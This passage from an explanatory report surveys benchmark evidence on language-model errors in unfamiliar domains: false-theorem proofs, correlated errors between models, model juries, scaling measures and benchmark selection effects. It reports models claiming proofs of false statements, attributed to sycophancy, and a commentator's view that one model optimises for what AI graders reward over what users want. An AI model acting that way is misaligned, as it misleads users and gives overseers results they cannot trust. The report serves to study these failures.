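At least one prominent ranking now gives some credit for abstaining. According to Raschka, in early November 2026 the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index weighted accuracy on this test at 10% and the non-hallucination rate at 5%. With these weights, the model in the server example would score 7.4 points by answering everything and about 9.7 by abstaining when unsure.

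### Proofs of false statements

A question can also contain a mistake, such as asking how to use a setting that doesn't exist. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a similar situation in BrokenArXiv, a benchmark on MathArena's platform for testing models on mathematics. The model is asked to prove a false statement, made by changing a result from the abstract of a recent paper. For example, the true statement that every differentiable function is continuous could be reversed to say that every continuous function is differentiable, which is false because the graph of a continuous function can have a corner.

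A model fails if its reply claims to have a proof, and passes if the reply says the statement is false or that the model can't prove it. Another language model grades the replies, and the creators found its grades almost perfectly accurate when they checked them. The grader only has to identify whether a reply attempts a proof, which is much easier than finding a gap in one.

The table compares results on the 87 false statements with accuracy on ArXivMath, a set of questions that also come from recent papers and have definite answers. The models had no tools in either test.

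| Model | ArXivMath: correct | BrokenArXiv: passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 74.1% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.0% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.8% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 56.2% | 13.7% |
| Step 3.5 Flash | 45.0% | 9.2% |

Mathematical ability doesn't explain these results well. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored almost the same on ArXivMath, but GPT-5.4 passed more than twice as often on BrokenArXiv. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 58% of the research questions correctly, yet it claimed to prove nearly all of the false statements.

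A model could score 100% on BrokenArXiv by refusing to prove anything, because every statement in it is false. Blanket refusal doesn't explain GPT-5.5's score, since the model also earned 98.2% on the proofs in the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. *Beyond Benchmarks* attributes the failures to sycophancy, a tendency to go along with the user. But the scores don't show whether a model went along with a statement it could have recognised as false or missed the error.

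These scores date from May 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 34 points higher than GPT-5.4, so results for one generation may say little about the next.

Another mathematics test, SOOHAK, has 340 sound problems and 99 that contradict themselves or have no clear answer. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems that have no solution* reports that recognising the flawed problems was one of the models' two main weaknesses.

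### When models make the same mistakes

If a model gives no warning, a user can put the same question to a second model and compare the answers. This works less well if both models tend to make the same mistakes.

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) compared models on questions taken from real research projects. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows LLMs still can't do real scientific research* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1, Grok-4 and GPT-5 often gave the same wrong answers, especially to the hardest questions. In chemistry and physics, the correlation between any two of them was above 0.8. The researchers attribute this to similar training data and training goals.

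The four models would miss some of the same questions even if their errors were unrelated. The table shows two chemistry topics from the study. Its middle column gives the share of questions that all four would miss in that case, assuming they were equally accurate.

| Topic | Average accuracy | All four wrong, if independent | All four wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of metal complexes | 25% | 32% | 40% |
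| Making metal-organic frameworks | 78% | 0.2% | 18% |

On the first topic, the models were usually wrong, so most of the overlap could be chance. On the second, chance is a very poor explanation. The percentages fit a set of 22 questions, four of which were missed by all four models. The models may have shared a gap in their knowledge, or those questions may have been much harder than the rest.

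The answer key can also be wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a test of more than 12,000 questions, and found 160 questions that every model missed. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same one of the nine wrong options. The study traced some of this agreement to flaws in the test, so the models may have been right in those cases.

Other studies have found shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two models often agree when both are wrong, and that this overlap is greater between more accurate models. In one dataset, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found that models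 from different families made identical errors on the hardest questions, but it couldn't identify the cause.

### What a second model can catch

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly. The table uses invented numbers to show how often the models would agree if their errors were unrelated and if their errors overlapped heavily.

| Outcome | Unrelated errors | Overlapping errors |
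|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Only one right | 32 | 10 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3 | 3 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 1 | 12 |

When their errors are unrelated, the two models agree on 65 questions and are right on 64 of them (98%). When their errors overlap, they agree on 87 and are right on 75 (86%), which is only slightly better than the 80% each model achieves alone. Comparing the two models' answers exposes 19 of the first model's 20 errors when the errors are unrelated, but only 8 when they overlap.

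*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures this overlap as the share of cases where both models give the same wrong answer, out of those where at least one is wrong. In the example, the share is 1/36 (3%) for unrelated errors and 12/25 (48%) for overlapping ones.

Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. If a question has only one right answer, two different answers prove that at least one model is wrong, however similar the models are. Cross-checking is therefore still useful for detecting errors, even when agreement between the models is only weak evidence that they are right.

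Majority voting helps less on the hardest questions, because the majority may share the error. A stronger model may help more than another of similar ability. On 86 especially hard questions from the scientific study, the standard models all scored below 12%. GPT-5-pro, which costs twelve times as much, scored 22.4% and answered nine questions that all the others missed.

Models can also check each other's reasoning, as in Saarinen's cryptographic work. MathArena had three models grade proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, then had people review the grades. The table shows how different graders scored the proofs written by two of the models.

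| Grader | Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
|---|---|---|
| After human review | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Three-model jury | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 85.7% | 66.1% |

The jury was much more accurate than Claude or Gemini alone, but no better than GPT-5.4. A jury is still useful when nobody knows in advance which model is the best grader. However, the human reviewers started from the automated grades, which may have moved their scores closer to the jury's.

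Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes a system that let a ChatGPT model consult a "council" including Claude and Gemini when it got stuck. The system solved six or seven of ten problems, at significant extra cost, while ChatGPT-5.5 Pro solved four or five. This is weak evidence for mixing models from different companies, because there were only ten problems and the council also gave the system more chances to revise its work.

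Shared errors matter especially when experts judge a new cryptographic attack. *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* (Ivezic, 2026) contrasts two cases. In April 2024, Yilei Chen posted an attack that would have threatened the new lattice standards, and within eight days two researchers had independently found the same bug in it. In July 2026, two teams posted very similar proofs about quantum encryption just over three hours apart. They had worked separately and in very different ways, but both credited GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas.

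Both teams may have found the natural solution, so this case doesn't show that they would also have made the same mistake. Ivezic makes the narrower point that two confirmations under different names no longer guarantee two separate lines of reasoning. Human experts also learn from the same books, but Ivezic argues that their mistakes still differ more than those of people who use the same model.

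Seyoon Ragavan, who wrote one of the July papers, also published a version of its security proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The checker contains no language model, so it can't share a model's blind spots. It covers only what the author formalises, and Ragavan states that the Lean version leaves out the paper's efficiency claim and one of its corollaries.

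## Whether the failures shrink with scale

Users would need fewer warnings and cross-checks if newer models made fewer errors in unfamiliar fields. Many of the error rates have fallen. It is harder to say whether models are still especially weak on unfamiliar material, because two reasonable ways of measuring that weakness can lead to opposite conclusions.

### The accuracy gap and the error ratio

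The accuracy gap is a model's accuracy on the familiar version of a task minus its accuracy on the unfamiliar version. The error ratio is its error rate on the unfamiliar version divided by its error rate on the familiar one. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Model | Familiar tasks right | Unfamiliar tasks right | Accuracy gap | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 80% | 50% | 30 points | 50/20 = 2.5 |
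| Newer | 98% | 88% | 10 points | 12/2 = 6 |

The gap between the unfamiliar and familiar error rates shrinks by two-thirds, while the ratio of the unfamiliar rate to the familiar rate more than doubles. Both can happen if familiar errors fall fast enough, because the gap equals the familiar error rate times one less than the ratio.

The newer model is better at both kinds of task. But a user who is used to one error in 50 on familiar work may stop checking, and will then miss errors in one of every eight answers on unfamiliar work. The ratio between the two error rates is therefore the better guide to where checking is needed.

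The 2024 tests of cloud functions show the same pattern. The gap between frequent and infrequent functions fell from 74 points for the 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeekCoder model to 55 points for the 33-billion-parameter model, but the error ratio rose from 4.5 to 6.5.

Both measures mislead when error rates are very high or zero. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded almost no messages in rare shift ciphers, so GPT-4's gap was larger than GPT-3.5's only because it did better on the common shift of 13. o1-preview made no errors on the common version of the acronym task, so its ratio is undefined. Most tests have no matched familiar version, so only their error rates can be tracked.

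### Size and training

Developers sometimes train several sizes of a model in much the same way, and comparing those models gives the cleanest evidence about the effect of size. Larger BLOOM models did better on rare facts, and larger DeepSeekCoder models did better on rare functions, but the BLOOM trend implied that a model would have to be impractically large to learn the rarest facts. These models date from 2022 to 2024.

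Comparisons of newer models can at least hold written reasoning constant. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports results on 37 benchmarks that a model must answer without writing a chain of thought (CoT) first. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored at least 98% on 10 of them, compared with 4 for GPT-5.5. The improvement could come from a larger network, different training data or more post-training, but not from longer written reasoning.

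The effect of post-training is easier to isolate because researchers can test the same model before and after it. In Huawei's experiment, the model wrote correct Ascend kernels more often after training, even with the same harness. In *OMEGA*, training a small model on two separate skills mostly didn't help it combine them. There seems to be no comparable public experiment on a frontier model.

### Reasoning and memory in unfamiliar games

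ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games designed to be new to every player. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and the goal by making moves. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public and found that people could solve all of them. When the test launched in 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%, according to R&D World.

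ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's scores at six reasoning settings in two harnesses.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. Each column shows the effect of inference compute, and each row shows the effect of the harness.

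More reasoning mostly helped in the standard harness, although Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little. In the provider's harness, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. Better memory added 36 points even at the maximum reasoning setting, and the best run cost about $19,000 instead of $26,000. The headline jump from 0.50% to 99.9% therefore reflects both a better model and a better harness. If the launch tests used a similar harness, the 62.7% is a fairer measure of the model.

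Astra also learned quickly. At the maximum setting in the provider's harness, it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. In a separate setup where it could run code, it wrote programs such as `maze_solver.py` for individual games, much as the Brainfuck agents wrote generators. These results are good evidence that a current model can work out unfamiliar rules from experience.

It is less clear how far the result extends. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, and ARC Prize doesn't treat the score as proof of general intelligence. Some of the games are public, so developers could have trained on similar ones.

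### Tools and mixed comparisons

The Terraform tests isolate the effect of documentation. GPT-4o with documentation solved more tasks than the newer GPT-5.4 without it. For work that depends on exact settings, providing documentation can help more than moving to a newer generation of model.

Few comparisons isolate a single change this well. The jumps on Brainfuck and AscendC each involved several changes at once, so they show what people can now get done but not which kind of scale was responsible.

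### Physics calculations

*Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)* (Chung, Gao et al., February 2025) tested models on 57 new problems in high-energy theory and cosmology. The models failed to solve most of the research-level problems, and the team judged the best models to be of limited use to researchers.

By October 2026, this kind of failure had largely disappeared. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on 50 unpublished calculations from across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring specialties much longer. Each agent could run programs both with and without web access, so the table isolates the effect of web access.

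| Agent | Solved with the web | Solved without the web |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

With web access, Astra's answers cost an average of $2.33 per problem. The only problem it missed involved finding the equation behind a given curve and some wordplay, and no other agent solved it either. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions.

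Across all five agents, web access raised the total only from 174 to 177 out of 250. Each agent ran only once, so differences of a few problems may be chance. Many problems need formulas from particular papers, and Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorised much of the literature. These subjects are specialised, but the training data probably covered them well. The result is therefore much better evidence about difficult calculations than about subjects with few documents.

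The problems also needed known methods. One was to find the Page time, a quantity from black hole theory, in four dimensions. An earlier paper had solved the five-dimensional version, so the agent had to adapt the equations and solve them numerically. Gemini and GLM used some of the five-dimensional formulas unchanged, which is a typical silent error. On another problem, Opus took its starting data from a related paper instead of the question. It didn't make that mistake when it had no web access.

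### Failures that came from the tests

Some earlier failures in physics were not errors by the models. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to the questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading, and only 19 to the model. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written in the equivalent form √6P/18.

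The largest correction to a research-level test was on CritPt. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 32.3% on its 70 problems, but it scored 87.5% on the 54 that the physicists kept after repairing some of them. Most of the difference came from grading. Before anyone changed a question, the model scored 82.6% on the 56 problems that the physicists reviewed when its answers were graded against their own answer key.

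The corrected scores may be a little too high. On four of the six benchmarks, the physicists checked only questions on which all of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts had been marked wrong, so they wouldn't have noticed a wrong answer that matched a wrong key. Comparing models on the corrected questions can also mislead. Kimi K3 scored 66.7% on CritPt and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 28.2%, but Kimi had tools and web search while Qwen had neither.

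The model often comes close to solving the problems it still gets wrong. When asked for the sum of three symmetry factors, it correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128, but in all four attempts it added their reciprocals, giving about 0.09 instead of 192. In other cases, it applied a correct result under conditions where the result does not hold.

A matching number doesn't prove that the argument behind it is sound. *PHYRD* (2026) has 63 problems on deriving published results and 43 on extending them to changed conditions. The remaining failures include missing arguments and faulty theoretical structure as well as algebra errors. These failures resemble the gaps that cryptographers found in models' security proofs.

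### Less common professional software

*Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) introduced GauntletBench, a benchmark of 100 tasks in five web applications: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The best agent succeeded on 19.1% of the tasks, while people with no special expertise succeeded on more than 80%.

*Workflow-GYM* found a similar weakness on 300 long tasks in more than 50 specialised programs. The strongest models succeeded about 30% of the time. The top score on OSWorld, which covers web applications and desktop software, is 86.1%, according to Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards*.

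The 67-point difference between OSWorld and GauntletBench isn't an accuracy gap as defined above, because the tasks and models differ. GauntletBench also focuses on judging time in video, reading graphics and reasoning about three-dimensional objects. A model that is poor at these skills would struggle even in a popular video editor. A better test of the effect of familiarity would have a model make the same edit in a well-known program and an obscure one.

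There seems to be no published rerun with the models released since June. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from below 1% to near its ceiling within the year, so the 19.1% figure is weak evidence of what agents could do in December.

### Judging research proposals

In August 2026, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) tested whether models could tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. Other researchers' scores supported that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time.

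Claude Fable 5 scored 60%. None of the other 18 models clearly beat chance, and the lowest scored about 41%. If all 19 had guessed, the luckiest could easily have come close to 60%. But Fable 5 rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and it improved by as much when it scored proposals one at a time, which suggests that luck isn't the whole explanation. Swapping the order of two proposals shifted some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points.

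These scores are hard to interpret mainly because the answer key is human judgement. Anthropic explains that tasks that are hard to verify leave no alternative, even though people often disagree. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussions and the filtering by confidence, and they had about six minutes per proposal for the initial scoring. A reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the time or the web search to form a considered opinion. The models clearly failed to predict these researchers' preferences, but nobody has tested whether the preferred proposals would lead to better research.

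### Old failures and new results

The table compares documented failures with the newest result on the same test or a corrected version of it. "Never rerun" means no newer model seems to have a public score.

| Task | Original result | Newest result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck programs | 5 of 80 solved (March 2026) | 79 of 80 (June 2026) | Tools, other conditions, possibly the model |
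| Schemes with known attacks | 9 of 49 broken (Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model) | 42 of 49 (Claude Mythos 5, July 2026) | Model |
| Terraform files | 41.4% (GPT-4o, a 2024 model) | 62.4% (GPT-5.4, 2026) | Model |
| Causes of Kubernetes outages | 47% (May 2026) | 56.2% (November 2026) | Model |
| Invented packages, best model | 3.59% of names (2024) | 3.63% (April 2026) | Models and method of counting |
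| Rejecting false theorems | 37.7% (GPT-5.4) | 71.7% (GPT-5.5, May 2026) | Model |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | 0.50% (at launch, 2026) | 99.9% (September 2026) | Model and harness |
| CritPt physics problems | 32.3% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 87.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, September 2026) | Grading and questions |
| Infrequent cloud functions | 39% (GPT-4o, 2024) | Never rerun | |
| Cryptography contest challenges | 56% (July 2025) | Never rerun | |
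| AscendC kernels | 2.5% (2025) | Never rerun | |
| Brainfuck without tools | 5 of 80 (March 2026) | Never rerun | |
| Less common professional software | 19.1% (June 2026) | Never rerun | |

Most of the retested failures became less common, some within months. Models still invented packages almost as often as before, though the newer study left out the strongest models. The CritPt score almost tripled without any change in the model. The table can't show whether the error ratio is falling along with the error rates, because none of the retested rows has a matched familiar task at both dates.

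### Are verifiable and open-ended tasks drifting apart?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their main experimental evidence comes from CRUX, a project in which frontier agents tried to do open-ended AI research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers.

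Such a divergence may arise because developers can train a model on millions of problems that a program marks, while expert judgement is slow, expensive and inconsistent. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes a model that solves extremely hard problems and seems very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but often misjudges what the user wanted. This is one person's assessment, but it fits what one would expect from training against automatic graders.

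Workplace tests support the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch AI's capability index, met the standard the group expects of an employee.

Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, but have made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Ansari and colleagues applied the kind of harness that had worked on mathematical conjectures to several open physics problems and didn't fully solve any. Mathematical conjectures are usually stated precisely, whereas physicists often have to decide what to calculate before they can start. Chandra and colleagues found agents poor at switching to a related, easier question when the original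 proved too hard, though they acknowledge that they can't quantify this impression.

The best evidence on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), which tests how well models design experiments on eight open-ended tasks typical of AI research. The model under test chooses experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent carries them out, so programming skill shouldn't affect the comparison. The score depends on how much computing the experiments need. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result, though the uncertainty is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

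Sherburn also tested models going back to 2023. By this measure, frontier models' efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that. Their final performance doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. On both measures, models improved at a kind of research where their progress is supposed to lag.

TasteVal is open-ended in the sense that many different experiments could work, but each task is fixed in advance and has a numerical result. In TASTE, a model must make a judgement before anyone has run an experiment. A model could therefore be good at learning from results but poor at choosing between untested ideas.

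The table of reruns supports only part of the claim by Kapoor and colleagues. All the large improvements are on tasks with definite answers, but results on two other tasks of that kind changed little (diagnosing outages) or not at all (invented packages). The table has no open-ended task with results from two dates, so it can't show that the difference between the two kinds of task is growing. CRUX can't show it yet either, since its creators have published only their first results and plan to repeat the tests.

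An agent's ability to check its own work may matter more than a grader's ability to check it. Agents writing Brainfuck could run their programs, attackers could run their scripts, and ARC players could see the effect of each move, whereas agents diagnosing outages had only a snapshot to work from. This doesn't explain every improvement. Without tools, GPT-5.4 still did better than GPT-4o at Terraform, and GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4 at rejecting false theorems.

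### How tests are chosen and retired

Testers usually stop using a benchmark once models solve it, then build a new one that models fail. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* lists three tests at or near their maximum scores: FrontierMath Tier 4 at 98%, ARC-AGI-3 at 99.9% and ExploitBench at 100%. ARC Prize is already planning its next generation of tests, and Vysotskyi and colleagues built GauntletBench partly because agents had saturated tests on popular applications.

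Suppose there are 100 kinds of task and current models can do 50 of them. Testers build a benchmark from the other 50, and the models score zero. A year later, new models can do 80, including 30 on the benchmark, so the testers keep only the remaining 20. The new models also score zero, although they can do 30 more kinds of task than the old ones. A list of the hardest current benchmarks will therefore make models look weak even as they improve.

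Choosing questions because a model failed them can also exaggerate later progress. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, it will miss about 50 on its first attempt. The model would start with a score of zero on a benchmark made of those 50, but on a second attempt it would get about 25 right, raising its score to about 50% without any improvement in the model.

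Other choices about what to test hide failures. Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue in *Cognitive Dark Matter* that benchmarks heavily favour abilities that models have already mastered and largely omit others, such as lifelong learning and awareness of one's own thinking. Tasks with clear answers are also easier to turn into tests. Chandra and colleagues left out problems without a checkable answer, so their 98% covers only the part of a physicist's work that comes after someone has settled on a precise question.

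Reruns are also selective. A company launching a model has an incentive to report the old tests on which it now does well, and nobody has to report the rest. Some independent testers also stop adding models to their leaderboards. Princeton University did this with its leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web*, a test of agents on live websites, to concentrate on measuring reliability. The rows marked "never rerun" may therefore include failures that newer models still make, along with many that they have overcome.

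A few designs reduce these problems. Chandra and colleagues asked experts for hard problems but didn't discard those that agents could solve, which makes the 50 problems more representative of what physicists calculate. CryptanalysisBench ran older and newer Claude models on the same schemes under the same conditions. *PHYRD* will add dated problems from newly published research and keep records of each version, so testers can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff.
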